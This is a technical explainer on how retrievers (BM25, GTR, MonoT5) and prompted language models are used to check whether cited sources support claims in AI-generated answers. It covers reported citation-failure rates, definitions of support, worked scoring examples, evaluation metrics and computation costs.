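# Retrievers and language models as checkers of whether cited evidence supports a generated answer

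## What an attributor has to decide

Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions in prose written by a language model, with links to web pages beside the sentences. Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents and the model then writes from them. The links let a reader check the answer, but readers seldom follow them, so software now does part of the checking. An attributor is a program that finds text supporting a statement in the answer, or judges whether a text already cited supports it. Some attributors are retrievers, the ranking programs behind search engines, which score a text by the words it shares with a query or by a learned measure of closeness in meaning. Others are large language models prompted to pick out evidence or give a verdict.

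### How often citations fail

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put about 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They ran a classifier called HallOumi on the 12,175 cited statements they could check, and it classified 47.1% as supported. The classifier was too strict. On 100 statements that people also labelled, its labels differed from theirs 19 times, and in 16 of those cases it rejected a statement they accepted. Correcting for such errors raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%), which leaves roughly four in ten cited statements without support. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

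Other measurements are lower. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split overviews for trending searches into 98,020 claims and found 11.0% of them unsupported. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested 761,495 citations from ten models with web search, including GPT-5, and counted 30.6% as failures. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

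Agnoli and her co-workers say that harder questions and a different checking program explain the gap between their figure and the 11%. The rule for support also differed. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it, while the health study checked each statement against the pages cited for it. Seo and colleagues scored every citation separately, so a sentence that draws on two pages can lose marks for both citations. A failure rate therefore depends partly on the attributor and on how its designers defined support.

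### Claim, evidence and support

A claim is a statement in a generated answer that a reader can check against evidence. It is often one sentence, sometimes part of one. Evidence is a sentence or passage that the answer cites, or could cite, for the claim.

In an invented example, a user asks "When did the Alden Bridge open?" and the system answers "It opened in 1932". A document about the bridge contains four sentences that might support the answer.

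| Candidate sentence | Relation to the claim | Supports it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Alden Bridge opened to traffic in 1932 | near copy | yes |
| Cars first crossed the span in 1932 | paraphrase | yes |
| The Alden Bridge did not open in 1932 as planned | contradiction in the same words | no |
| The Alden Bridge is repainted every ten years | same topic, nothing about the opening | no |

The usual test for support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader, at some chosen level of confidence, would affirm the statement "According to P, s". The test applies to what the sentence means in context. For example, the reader must first restate "It opened in 1932" as "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932", and then test the restatement, which linguists call an explicature. If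 the context leaves it unclear what "it" refers to, the sentence fails regardless of the source.

Rashkin and colleagues used a strict test in their own studies. Annotators first read the system's output without the source and said whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the source and answered yes or no to whether it supported all of the information. An output failed if it contained even one unsupported detail, slightly changed a detail, or misled by omission.

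A strict standard still requires judgment. The paraphrase in the table supports the claim only if the reader takes "the span" to mean the Alden Bridge and the first cars to mark its opening. Rashkin and colleagues give a similar case in which a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to add the times and know that these three films are the trilogy. For hard cases like this, the group had five people rate each item and took the majority view.

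### What support is not

Support is separate from truth. If the bridge opened in 1934 and the near copy contains a misprint, the near copy still supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out and treated source quality as a matter for another measure. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, give the practical reason that judging whether a statement is factual is difficult for all but the simplest questions, whereas a pointer to a source lets readers assess the source themselves. The health study provides some evidence that support and accuracy differ in practice. Agnoli and colleagues graded the same overviews against criteria written by physicians and found a correlation of 0.01 between those grades and the share of supported statements. This is weaker evidence than the near-zero correlation suggests, because the criteria heavily reward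 coverage and 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content. A short overview can therefore be fully supported and still score poorly because it leaves so much out.

A text is relevant to a query if it is about what the query asks, which is a weaker relation than support. The contradiction in the table is highly relevant to the question of when the bridge opened, and a person researching the bridge would want to see it, but it does not support the answer. The repainting sentence shares only the subject. Search engines are built to find relevant text, and that purpose gives no reason to rank the contradiction low.

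Textual similarity is different again. The restated claim, "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932", has six words. The near copy contains all six, and the contradiction contains five, or all six if a program treats "open" and "opened" as the same word. The paraphrase contains three ("the", "in" and "1932"), and so does the repainting sentence ("the", "Alden" and "Bridge"). Counting shared words therefore ranks the contradiction above the paraphrase, although the paraphrase confirms the claim, and gives the paraphrase and the repainting sentence the same score.

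A document can support a statement without having caused the model to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced the model in producing it. A model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answer from memory, and then attach a retrieved document that seems to fit. The citation is correct but unfaithful if that document says Berlin is the capital, and incorrect as well if it only praises Berlin's nightlife. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between corroborative attribution, which compares the content of a source with the content of the output, and contributive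 attribution, which concerns the training data. Corroborative attribution does not depend on the model, so the same sentences would support "It opened in 1932" whichever model wrote it. Attributors that compare claim and evidence are corroborative, so even a perfect score from one does not show that the model used the page it cites.

### Finding evidence and judging a citation

Attributors have two jobs: finding evidence and judging citations. To find evidence, the program must take a claim and a document and return the sentences that support the claim. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) describes systems of this kind, which map the text of an answer back to its source document. To judge a citation, the program must take a claim and its existing citation and accept or reject the citation.

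The literature often doesn't distinguish adding citations from verifying them. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, define post-hoc citation as a step that "adds or verifies citations after drafting". Other terms are also used loosely. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that three-quarters wrote about citing evidence and 62% about attributing, often using both terms in the same paper for closely related work.

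In one of the designs Bohnet and colleagues tested, a language model answers a question from memory. To find evidence, a retriever then searches with the question and answer joined together, and the system cites the highest-scoring passage that contains the answer. To judge that evidence, human raters or an entailment model (a classifier trained to say whether one text follows from another) decide whether the passage supports the answer. The judging step is needed because, in the bridge example, requiring a passage to contain "1932" removes the sentence about repainting but keeps the one that contradicts the answer.

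A judge can also find evidence by checking each claim against every sentence of a document, though for an answer of 20 claims and a document of 300 sentences that means 6,000 verdicts. A retriever can also judge if someone decides which scores count as acceptance. Finding evidence only requires scoring supporting sentences above the other sentences in the same document, but judging requires scores that mean the same thing across claims and documents, because there may be nothing else to compare the citation with.

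The task of finding evidence changes with how much the program must find. *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (2024) reports that retrieval systems did well when only their first choice counted, while a system that split up the answer and selected evidence with an entailment model did better when several choices counted. A reader checking one date needs only a single good sentence, but an auditor looking for every passage that bears on a claim needs paraphrases as well as near copies.

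### Rankings and verdicts

A retriever scores each candidate against the query and sorts the candidates by score, but the sorting does not separate those that support the claim from those that don't. If we remove the near copy and the paraphrase from the document about the bridge, the retriever still puts one of the remaining sentences first. A verdict has to allow for the possibility that none of the sentences supports the claim. To get a verdict from a ranking, a designer must add a rule, either a threshold (accept every sentence above a certain score) or a top-k cut-off (accept the k best, whatever their scores).

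A language model or an entailment model can give the verdict directly, and the verdict can be finer than yes or no. Xu and colleagues used five labels. In the bridge example, the near copy would count as clear support and the paraphrase as vague support, which a reader has to infer. The contradiction would make the claim incorrect, and the repainting sentence would make it omitted, meaning that the source does not address it. If the answer cited both the near copy and the contradiction, the label would be ambiguous. A yes-or-no verdict merges incorrect, omitted and ambiguous claims. Of the 98,020 claims in the study, 7.0% were omitted, 2.7% incorrect and 1.4% ambiguous, so most failures were claims that the source did not address, and fewer were claims that it contradicted.

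### Measuring an attributor

Precision is the share of the sentences a program returns that support the claim. Recall is the share of all supporting sentences that the program returns. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. F1 at k is the F1 of the k highest-scoring sentences. Suppose a retriever gives the near copy a score of 0.9, the contradiction 0.8, the paraphrase 0.5 and the repainting sentence 0.3. F1 at 2 is then the F1 of the near copy and the contradiction.

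| k | Sentence added | Precision | Recall | F1 at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near copy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | contradiction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paraphrase | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | repainting sentence | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The list with the best F1 in the table includes a sentence that contradicts the claim. No choice of k gives a perfect result here, because the contradiction ranks above the paraphrase.

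Measuring recall also requires someone to have marked every supporting sentence, which is feasible for one document but nearly impossible for the web or an encyclopedia. Bohnet and colleagues note that Natural Questions, a widely used set of real search questions, has only one marked supporting passage per question. A later project searched for more, but raised the average only to 1.57. A program scored against such labels loses points when it finds a good passage that nobody marked.

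AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen supporting sentence scores above a randomly chosen non-supporting one, with ties counting half. The bridge example gives four pairs. The near copy scores above both the contradiction and the repainting sentence, while the paraphrase scores above the repainting sentence but below the contradiction. The supporting sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Adding ten points to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a designer cannot tell from a high AUROC where to put the threshold.

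The choice between F1 and AUROC matters most in the judging job, because the share of good citations varies widely between collections. A useless judge that accepts every citation would reach a precision of 0.89, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.94 on the claims of Xu and colleagues, 89% of which had support. On the health statements, its F1 would be only 0.64, assuming the classifier's figure of 47.1% support is correct. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on both collections.

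## How BM25, embedding retrievers and MonoT5 score evidence

Ramu and colleagues tested three retrievers, BM25, GTR and MonoT5, as attributors, and *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* tested the same three. Both studies used the claim as the search query and scored each sentence of the source as a separate document.

BM25 compares the words of the claim and the evidence directly. GTR turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and then compares the vectors. MonoT5 processes both texts together and returns one score. In the bridge example, none of the three can determine which span the paraphrase refers to, because each receives that sentence without the ones around it.

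### BM25

BM25 comes from Okapi, a search system built at City University in London. Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994), in *Okapi at TREC-3*, made it by merging two earlier formulas that treated document length differently. Most software now uses the version in the search library Lucene, which Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, writes out in full. The score of a sentence is a sum over the words of the claim, and each word contributes

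idf × tf ÷ (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L ÷ Lavg))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the sentence, L is the sentence's length in words, and Lavg is the average sentence length in the collection. The designer chooses k1 and b. A word not in the sentence has a tf of zero and contributes nothing.

The factor idf, inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If the collection has N sentences and n of them contain the word, then

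idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

In a document of 130 sentences, a word that occurs in one sentence has an idf of 4.47, and a word that occurs in 100 sentences has an idf of 0.27.

The rest of the formula handles repetition and length. In a sentence of average length, with k1 at 1.2, a word that occurs once scores 45% of its idf. Two occurrences score 63% and ten score 89%, but the score never reaches 100%. This levelling off is called saturation, and a higher k1 makes it slower. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it by assuming that how often a word repeats depends on whether the document is about the concept the word names. The count is only evidence of whether it is, so more repetition raises the score, but never above what the word would score if we knew for certain that the document was about the concept.

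The parameter b controls how much BM25 adjusts word counts for document length. A long document's counts need scaling down if it is wordy, but not if it covers more material. Setting b to 0 ignores length, and setting it to 1 scales the counts fully. Robertson and Zaragoza report that b between 0.5 and 0.8 and k1 between 1.2 and 2 work reasonably well in many circumstances.

These settings come from work on whole documents. A single sentence rarely repeats a word, so when BM25 scores one, saturation has little effect and the score is close to a weighted count of shared words, with a small correction for length.

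### The bridge sentences under BM25

The scores below assume that the four bridge sentences are the whole collection, that k1 is 1.2 and b is 0.75, and that the program ignores capitalization but keeps every word. The sentences average 8.25 words. "The" occurs in all four sentences and has an idf of 0.11. "Alden", "Bridge", "in" and "1932" each occur in three and have an idf of 0.36. "Opened" occurs in one and has an idf of 1.20. The last column shows the scores when the program treats "open" and "opened" as the same word.

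| Sentence | Claim words it contains | Sum of idf | Factor for count and length | Score | Score if "open" matches "opened" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near copy | all six | 2.736 | 0.460 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| contradiction | the, Alden, Bridge, in, 1932 | 1.532 | 0.418 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| paraphrase | the, in, 1932 | 0.819 | 0.485 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| repainting sentence | the, Alden, Bridge | 0.819 | 0.460 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

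BM25 gives the contradiction a score of 0.64 and the paraphrase 0.40. It adds up scores only for words that appear in the claim, and "not" isn't one of them, so the word affects the contradiction's score only by making the sentence longer. Without it, the score would be 0.66.

The result does not depend much on the collection being tiny. The contradiction contains every claim word that the paraphrase does, plus "Alden" and "Bridge", so the paraphrase can score higher only by being shorter. At these settings, its shorter length raises its score by about 16%. That would be enough if "Alden" and "Bridge" had almost no weight, which could happen in a document that names the bridge in nearly every sentence.

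Matching "open" with "opened" makes the problem worse. The contradiction then scores 0.93, and the near copy stays ahead at 1.02 only because it is two words shorter. Search engines match such words by stemming, which cuts them down to a common root. Lù found that stemming raised BM25's average ranking quality from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100 on BEIR, a group of search benchmarks, but it can also bring a contradiction closer to the top.

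BM25 also ignores word order, so "The bridge replaced the ferry" and "The ferry replaced the bridge" get the same score for any claim. Robertson and Zaragoza discuss why attempts to add word positions have brought only small gains in search, and they suggest that a person could often judge a document's relevance even with its words scrambled. That may well be right for relevance, but it is wrong for support, since a reader of the scrambled ferry sentence couldn't tell which replaced the other.

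### Versions of BM25

Software packages differ in the details of the BM25 formula. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) compared eight versions on three newspaper collections and found no significant differences in ranking quality, so the choice of version hardly matters for searching an archive.

The choice of idf formula can matter a lot when the "archive" is one document cut into sentences. The original idf lacks the "1 +" inside the logarithm, so it is negative for any word that occurs in more than half of the collection. Few useful search words are that common in a newspaper archive, but a bridge's name may be in an article about that bridge. With the original idf, all four bridge sentences get negative scores, because sharing a common word with the claim lowers a sentence's score. The repainting sentence ranks first at −1.79, the paraphrase second at −1.89,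 and the near copy only third at −2.18. Kamphuis and colleagues recommend a version without negative scores on general grounds, and sentence-level attribution nearly requires one.

Another common variant multiplies every score by k1 + 1. The ranking stays the same, but the near copy's score rises from 1.26 to 2.77, so a threshold set in one package may fail in another. The scores also don't translate into probabilities. Robertson and Zaragoza start from the probability that a document is relevant, but they drop every term that doesn't affect the ranking as they derive the formula, and they note that the steps are hard to reverse. The maximum score also depends on the claim. A sentence can't score more than the sum of the idf values of the claim's words, so the maximum is higher for a claim full of rare names than for one in everyday words.

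If a claim uses "bridge" three times, the standard BM25 formula counts the word three times. The original BM25 also had a saturation setting for repeated query words, but experiments suggested that it was unimportant, and most versions dropped it. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) revisits query saturation for long queries that call for reasoning, and compares the plain count with a version that applies saturation and length normalisation to the query as well as the document. Answer sentences are usually longer than search queries, so a designer who uses whole sentences as queries has some reason to test both versions.

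### GTR and other embedding retrievers

An embedding retriever can match two texts that share no words. Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, built the embedding retriever GTR from T5, a Google language model. T5 has an encoder, which turns input text into vectors, and a decoder, which generates the output text. GTR keeps only the encoder.

The design is called a "dual encoder" because one encoder handles the question and another handles the passage. In GTR the two share all their parameters, so in effect one network runs twice. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a vector for each, and averages these into a single vector of 768 numbers. The model comes in four sizes, from 110 million to 4.8 billion parameters, and all of them produce 768 numbers whether the text is six words long or several hundred.

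GTR's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The program multiplies the vectors position by position, adds the products to get the dot product, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Doubling every number in one vector doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Some embedding retrievers use the plain dot product, so a vector's length affects the score.

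The network learns which texts belong close together from pairs of questions and matching passages. Ni and colleagues trained it in batches of 2,048 pairs. For each question, the passage paired with it is the right choice and the passages from the other pairs serve as wrong ones. Training adjusts the network to raise the fraction

exp(sim(question, right passage) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(sim(question, passage) ÷ τ) over all passages in the batch

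where sim is the cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, is 0.01. This is contrastive training, since it rewards the network for scoring the right passage above the others. With so low a temperature, small gaps go a long way. If the right passage's cosine is 0.15 above that of every other passage in the batch, the fraction already exceeds 0.999. Adding the same amount to every similarity would leave the fraction unchanged. Training therefore settles how far apart the scores should be, but does not fix a level that means "match", and a cosine of 0.8 has no meaning in itself.

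The training had two stages. The first used 2 billion question-and-answer pairs from Reddit, Stack Overflow and similar sites, which are plentiful but unchecked. The second used MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of real Bing queries with passages labelled as relevant. At this stage Ni and colleagues also added hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that a retriever might easily mistake for relevant ones. Adding the labelled data raised the largest model's average score on the BEIR datasets other than MS MARCO from 0.332 to 0.458, on a scale from 0 to 1.

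GTR's training explains why it may find the paraphrase but also accept the contradiction. The paraphrase, "Cars first crossed the span in 1932," and the contradiction, "The Alden Bridge did not open in 1932 as planned," are both plausible replies to a question about when a bridge opened, so training may place both vectors near texts about openings. The training procedure does not require negative examples that contradict the right answer. The attributor also uses GTR slightly outside its training, because it inputs a statement where the training data had a question.

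### What is lost in a single vector

An embedding retriever encodes each evidence sentence before it receives a claim. The 768 numbers that represent "The Alden Bridge opened to traffic in 1932" are therefore the same whether the claim concerns the year, the name or the traffic. To score a claim, the retriever compares the claim's vector with the sentence's vector. It can't go back to the sentence to check whether the year there matches the year in the claim.

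Averaging adds to the problem, because "not" supplies only about one in ten of the token vectors in the contradiction. The encoder lets every token influence the vectors of the others, so it could learn to spread the effect of a negation through the whole sentence. But it will do so only if that helps during training, and telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones seldom depends on a "not". Ni and colleagues found that larger encoders rank search results better with the same 768 numbers, so the size of the vector is not the only constraint.

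### MonoT5

MonoT5 avoids this loss by taking in the claim and the evidence together. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, built it from the whole of T5, encoder and decoder. The input follows a fixed template. For the paraphrase it would be

Query: The Alden Bridge opened in 1932 Document: Cars first crossed the span in 1932 Relevant:

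During training the model learned to continue this text with the word "true" if the document was relevant to the query and "false" if it was not. To score a pair, the program does not need the word itself. At each step of writing, T5 computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce next, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. MonoT5 uses only the logits of "true" and "false" at the first step, and combines them with a softmax, which *RankT5* (2022) writes as

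score = exp(z_true) ÷ (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

where z_true and z_false are the two logits. If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.88. If they are equal, it is 0.5. Nogueira and colleagues arrived at this by trial and error. When they ranked documents by the logit of "true" alone, or ran the softmax over the whole vocabulary, ranking quality fell almost to zero.

MonoT5 was trained on about 500,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage from MS MARCO, along with passages labelled as not relevant. Unlike GTR, it was trained to classify one pair at a time. According to *RankT5*, this may reduce its ranking quality, because its training never compares one document with another. It could be an advantage for an attributor that must judge a single citation, since the model learned to judge each pair on its own.

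A cross-encoder such as MonoT5 lets every token of the claim and every token of the evidence influence each other in every layer. It can therefore compare "opened" in the claim with "did not open" in the evidence, or compare two years digit by digit. The design makes these comparisons possible, but the model must learn through training to make them and use them in its score.

The benefit of joint reading is less clear in search results than one might expect. Nogueira and colleagues measured mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage and ignores anything below tenth place. BM25 alone scored 0.184. Reordering its top 1,000 passages with MonoT5 raised the score to 0.363 with the smallest model and 0.383 with the next size up. But Ni and colleagues report 0.366 for the smallest GTR and 0.388 for the largest, and GTR only compares a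 vector for the question with a vector for the passage. The comparison puts MonoT5 at a slight disadvantage, because it could only reorder what BM25 had found, while GTR searched the whole collection. Still, comparing vectors seems to have been enough for much of what these search questions required. Judging support depends on details more often than judging relevance does, so joint reading can help more there, provided that training rewards attention to those details.

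MonoT5 takes at most 512 tokens, which is enough for a claim and a sentence. For whole newspaper articles, Nogueira and colleagues split the text into overlapping windows of ten sentences and used the highest window score as the article's score. An attributor could do the same to supply the missing context for "the span", although the citation would then point to ten sentences instead of one.

MonoT5 scores a sentence by reading it together with the claim. Unlike an embedding retriever, it never produces a sentence vector that can be stored and compared with a later claim. Papers that divide attributors into retrievers and language models, as Ramu and colleagues do, group MonoT5 with GTR because both return a score for each sentence. The grouping is convenient, but a good result for MonoT5 is evidence for reading claim and evidence together, not for using embeddings.

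### Why a relevance label is not a support label

In MonoT5's output, "true" is a code for "relevant". It does not mean that the claim is true or that the evidence supports it. Other words work about as well when the model is trained on all the data. Nogueira and colleagues retrained the smallest model with different pairs of words. With all the training data, "true" and "false" gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.355, "hot" and "cold" gave 0.353, and "apple" and "orange" gave 0.358. When the meanings were swapped, so that "false" stood for relevant, the model still reached 0.340. The choice of words mattered more with only 2,000 training examples, where "true" and "false" scored highest at 0.238 and "hot" and "cold" scored 0.205. They take this as a sign that T5 relies on what it already knows about words when examples are scarce.

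The score's meaning therefore depends on the training labels, and the MS MARCO labels mark which passages are relevant to a question. If a user asks when the Alden Bridge opened, a passage that gives 1932 and one that gives 1934 are both relevant, because each offers an answer. The question contains no year to compare with the one in the passage. An attributor changes the task by replacing the question with "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932." The query now contains a year, but the model has had little training in checking a stated fact against a passage.

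Bohnet and colleagues' instructions require the source to back the whole answer, so a human rater who follows them must reject the passage with 1934, although someone rating relevance would have no reason to.

All three retrievers have the same difficulty. GTR, too, was trained on MS MARCO. BM25 was not trained on labels, but Robertson and Zaragoza built its theory around relevance, which they describe at one point as "the user would like to be pointed to this document". By that standard, the contradiction's high rank is correct.

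A sentence that supports a claim is nearly always relevant to it, so a good relevance score should still rank most supporting sentences near the top and the repainting sentence lower. The errors to expect are high scores for sentences that are relevant but don't support the claim.

Even as a measure of relevance, MonoT5's score is hard to read as a probability for this task. Nogueira and colleagues trained it on batches in which half of the pairs were relevant. In the test documents of *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension*, an answer sentence had on average 1.6 supporting sentences out of 130, or about 1.2%. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability when half of the candidates are relevant, it means only about 10% when 1.2% are. This calculation is rough, because it treats relevance and support as the same thing and assumes that the score was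 accurate to begin with.

MonoT5 falls short as a check on support because it is trained on relevance labels, rather than because of its architecture. An entailment model can take in a pair of texts in the same way, but it is trained on entailment labels.

### What each retriever costs to run

How much computation a retriever needs depends mainly on how much work it can do before the claim arrives. A model pass is one run of a neural network on one input. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of 20 claims and 300 sentences.

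| Retriever | Prepared in advance | Passes when one claim arrives, for n sentences | Total passes, 20 claims and 300 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | the contribution of each word in each sentence | 0 | 0 |
| GTR | one vector per sentence (n passes, once) | 1 | 320 |
| MonoT5 | nothing | n | 6,000 |

BM25 needs no training and no neural network. A word's contribution to a document's score depends only on the collection, so Lù's program computes all the contributions while it builds the index. When a query arrives, the program looks up the contributions of the query's words and adds them up for each document. It stores contributions only for the words that a document contains, because a full table for 2 million documents and 200,000 different words would take 1.6 terabytes. The program answered about 12 queries a second on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, and around a thousand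 a second on the smallest collections.

GTR must run its encoder once for every evidence sentence, but it can reuse the vectors for every later claim. Each new claim then takes one pass and a quick dot product with each sentence's vector. At four bytes per number, a vector takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 300 sentences need under a megabyte, while the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO need about 27 gigabytes. Ni and colleagues measured 17 milliseconds per pass for the smallest model and 349 for the largest, running one input of 128 tokens at a time. At those speeds, the 320 passes in the table take about 5 seconds with the smallest model and just under 2 minutes with the largest. Encoding sentences in advance helps less when a user uploads a new document and checks one answer against it, since the program must encode all the sentences while the user waits.

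MonoT5 can't compute anything in advance because its input includes the claim. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes that ranking with this kind of model takes one pass for every pair of texts. If a pass took 17 milliseconds, as with the smallest GTR, the 6,000 passes would take 102 seconds. MonoT5 is probably slower than that at the same model size, because its input holds two texts and its decoder also has to run. Processing many pairs at once reduces the total time, and for one document the total is often acceptable.

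Running MonoT5 on every document in a large collection is impractical, so designers use it as a reranker, a program that reorders a shortlist. *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking with Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2021), the account of MonoT5 that Ramu and colleagues cite, places it directly after a keyword search. The number of model passes then depends on the length of the shortlist, not the size of the collection.

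Running MonoT5 only on BM25's shortlist saves computation, but it can exclude supporting evidence. BM25 favors sentences that share words with the claim, and MonoT5 scores only the sentences BM25 passes on. If BM25 passed on its two top-scoring sentences from the bridge document, MonoT5 would score the near copy and the contradiction but not the paraphrase, which supports the claim.

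## How a prompted language model checks evidence

BM25, GTR and MonoT5 score relevance. With a large language model, a designer can instead define support in the prompt. Designers use a selection prompt to find evidence and a verdict prompt to judge a citation. Researchers call a model that gives verdicts an LLM judge.

### Selecting sentences

Ramu and colleagues' selection prompt contains the user's question, the answer, the claim and the candidate sentences. The model must return at most two supporting sentences, copied word for word, with the most relevant first. If no sentence supports the claim, it must return an empty list.

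For the bridge example, a program could send the model the question "When did the Alden Bridge open?", the claim "It opened in 1932" and the four sentences, numbered in the order of the first table. The correct response is "1, 2". To produce this response, the model has to use the question to work out what "it" refers to, account for the "not" in sentence 3, and read "the span" in sentence 2 as the Alden Bridge. The model can use the other sentences in the list to interpret "the span", whereas a retriever scores each sentence separately. If sentences 1 and 2 were missing, the correct response would be an empty list.

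Returning sentence numbers takes fewer tokens than copying the sentences. But copying lets the program search the document for the returned text and discard anything the model altered or made up. A wrong number still points to a real sentence, so the program can't detect the mistake.

The two-sentence limit lowers recall when more than two sentences support the claim, but some limit may be useful. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), a study of long documents with text and images, found that prompted models often cite too much text. Its alternative to prompting uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, so the model doesn't have to generate a list of citations. On the same model, this took 2.2 seconds per question versus 15.7 for prompting, but it requires access to the model's internals.

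Ramu and colleagues also had to shorten the input, so they gave the models only the 100 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Documents in their two datasets averaged 130 and 517 sentences. In the dataset with longer documents, the models therefore received less than a fifth of the average document, and they could not select a paraphrase that BM25 ranked below the top 100. Newer models accept much longer inputs, so a designer can often skip this step.

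### Verdicts and their labels

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge cited answers that research groups had submitted to a shared evaluation. Their prompt contains one answer sentence and one cited passage, and suggests using Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. The model must reply with full support, partial support or no support, and nothing else. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues also tried showing several passages at once and had the impression that one at a time worked better, but they give no figures.

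Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, asked eight models two separate yes-or-no questions, one about relevance and one about support. In their example, a claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the textbook is relevant but does not support the claim. The two questions still overlapped, because the relevance prompt also mentions "supporting information". Six models helped to label the test data, and of the 378 verdicts they split on, 263 concerned relevance.

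Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, used four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. They built 161,174 examples from a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things), including 23,963 for testing. The correct labels for the bridge sentences differ between the three sets.

| Evidence | Yes or no | Full, partial or none | Four labels |
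|---|---|---|---|
| near copy | supported | full | supportive |
| paraphrase | supported | full | supportive |
| contradiction | not supported | none | contradictory |
| repainting sentence | not supported | none | irrelevant |

These labels are correct for the paraphrase only if the judge also sees enough of the document to identify "the span". None of the four sentences partially supports the claim, but the near copy would partially support a longer one, such as "The Alden Bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry". Some evaluators use only the labels supportive, contradictory and irrelevant, none of which is correct for that pair.

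Finer labels are more useful to an editor, who should correct a contradicted claim but may only need a better source for a claim with an irrelevant citation. But they are also harder to assign. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt reached an F1 of 0.77 on supportive evidence and 0.46 on partially supportive evidence. The models tested often mistook partial support for full support when the claim and the evidence shared key words. For example, one model accepted a sentence about a video game's designer as support for a claim about the game's soundtrack. A language model can make the same kind of mistake as BM25, even though it has the information to avoid it.

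### Getting a graded score

If a model returns only labels, a designer can't rank two citations that are both labeled as supported, or make the check slightly stricter by moving a threshold. The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a number. In *Taming Variability* (2025), a model grades short answers from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes a low, a middle and a high example to keep the scores from bunching together.

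If the designer has access to token probabilities, the program can compute a score much as MonoT5 does. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula as

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) is the total probability of all tokens that express a yes, such as "Yes" and "YES", and P(no) is the same for no. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "YES" 0.22 and "No" 0.08, the score is 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90. A bare verdict would be "yes" whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99, so it discards most of the information that could rank citations. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens, which can leave one of the verdicts out of the calculation.

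A model's token probabilities can be accurate when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods by having a judge estimate, for 490 pairs of answers, the chance that the first answer was better. The stated probabilities differed from the observed rates by 0.12 on average, and the token probabilities by 0.27. Where the token probabilities averaged 0.98, the first answer was better only 61% of the time. Because the judge was comparing answers rather than checking citations, a designer who needs support scores should test both methods on labelled citations.

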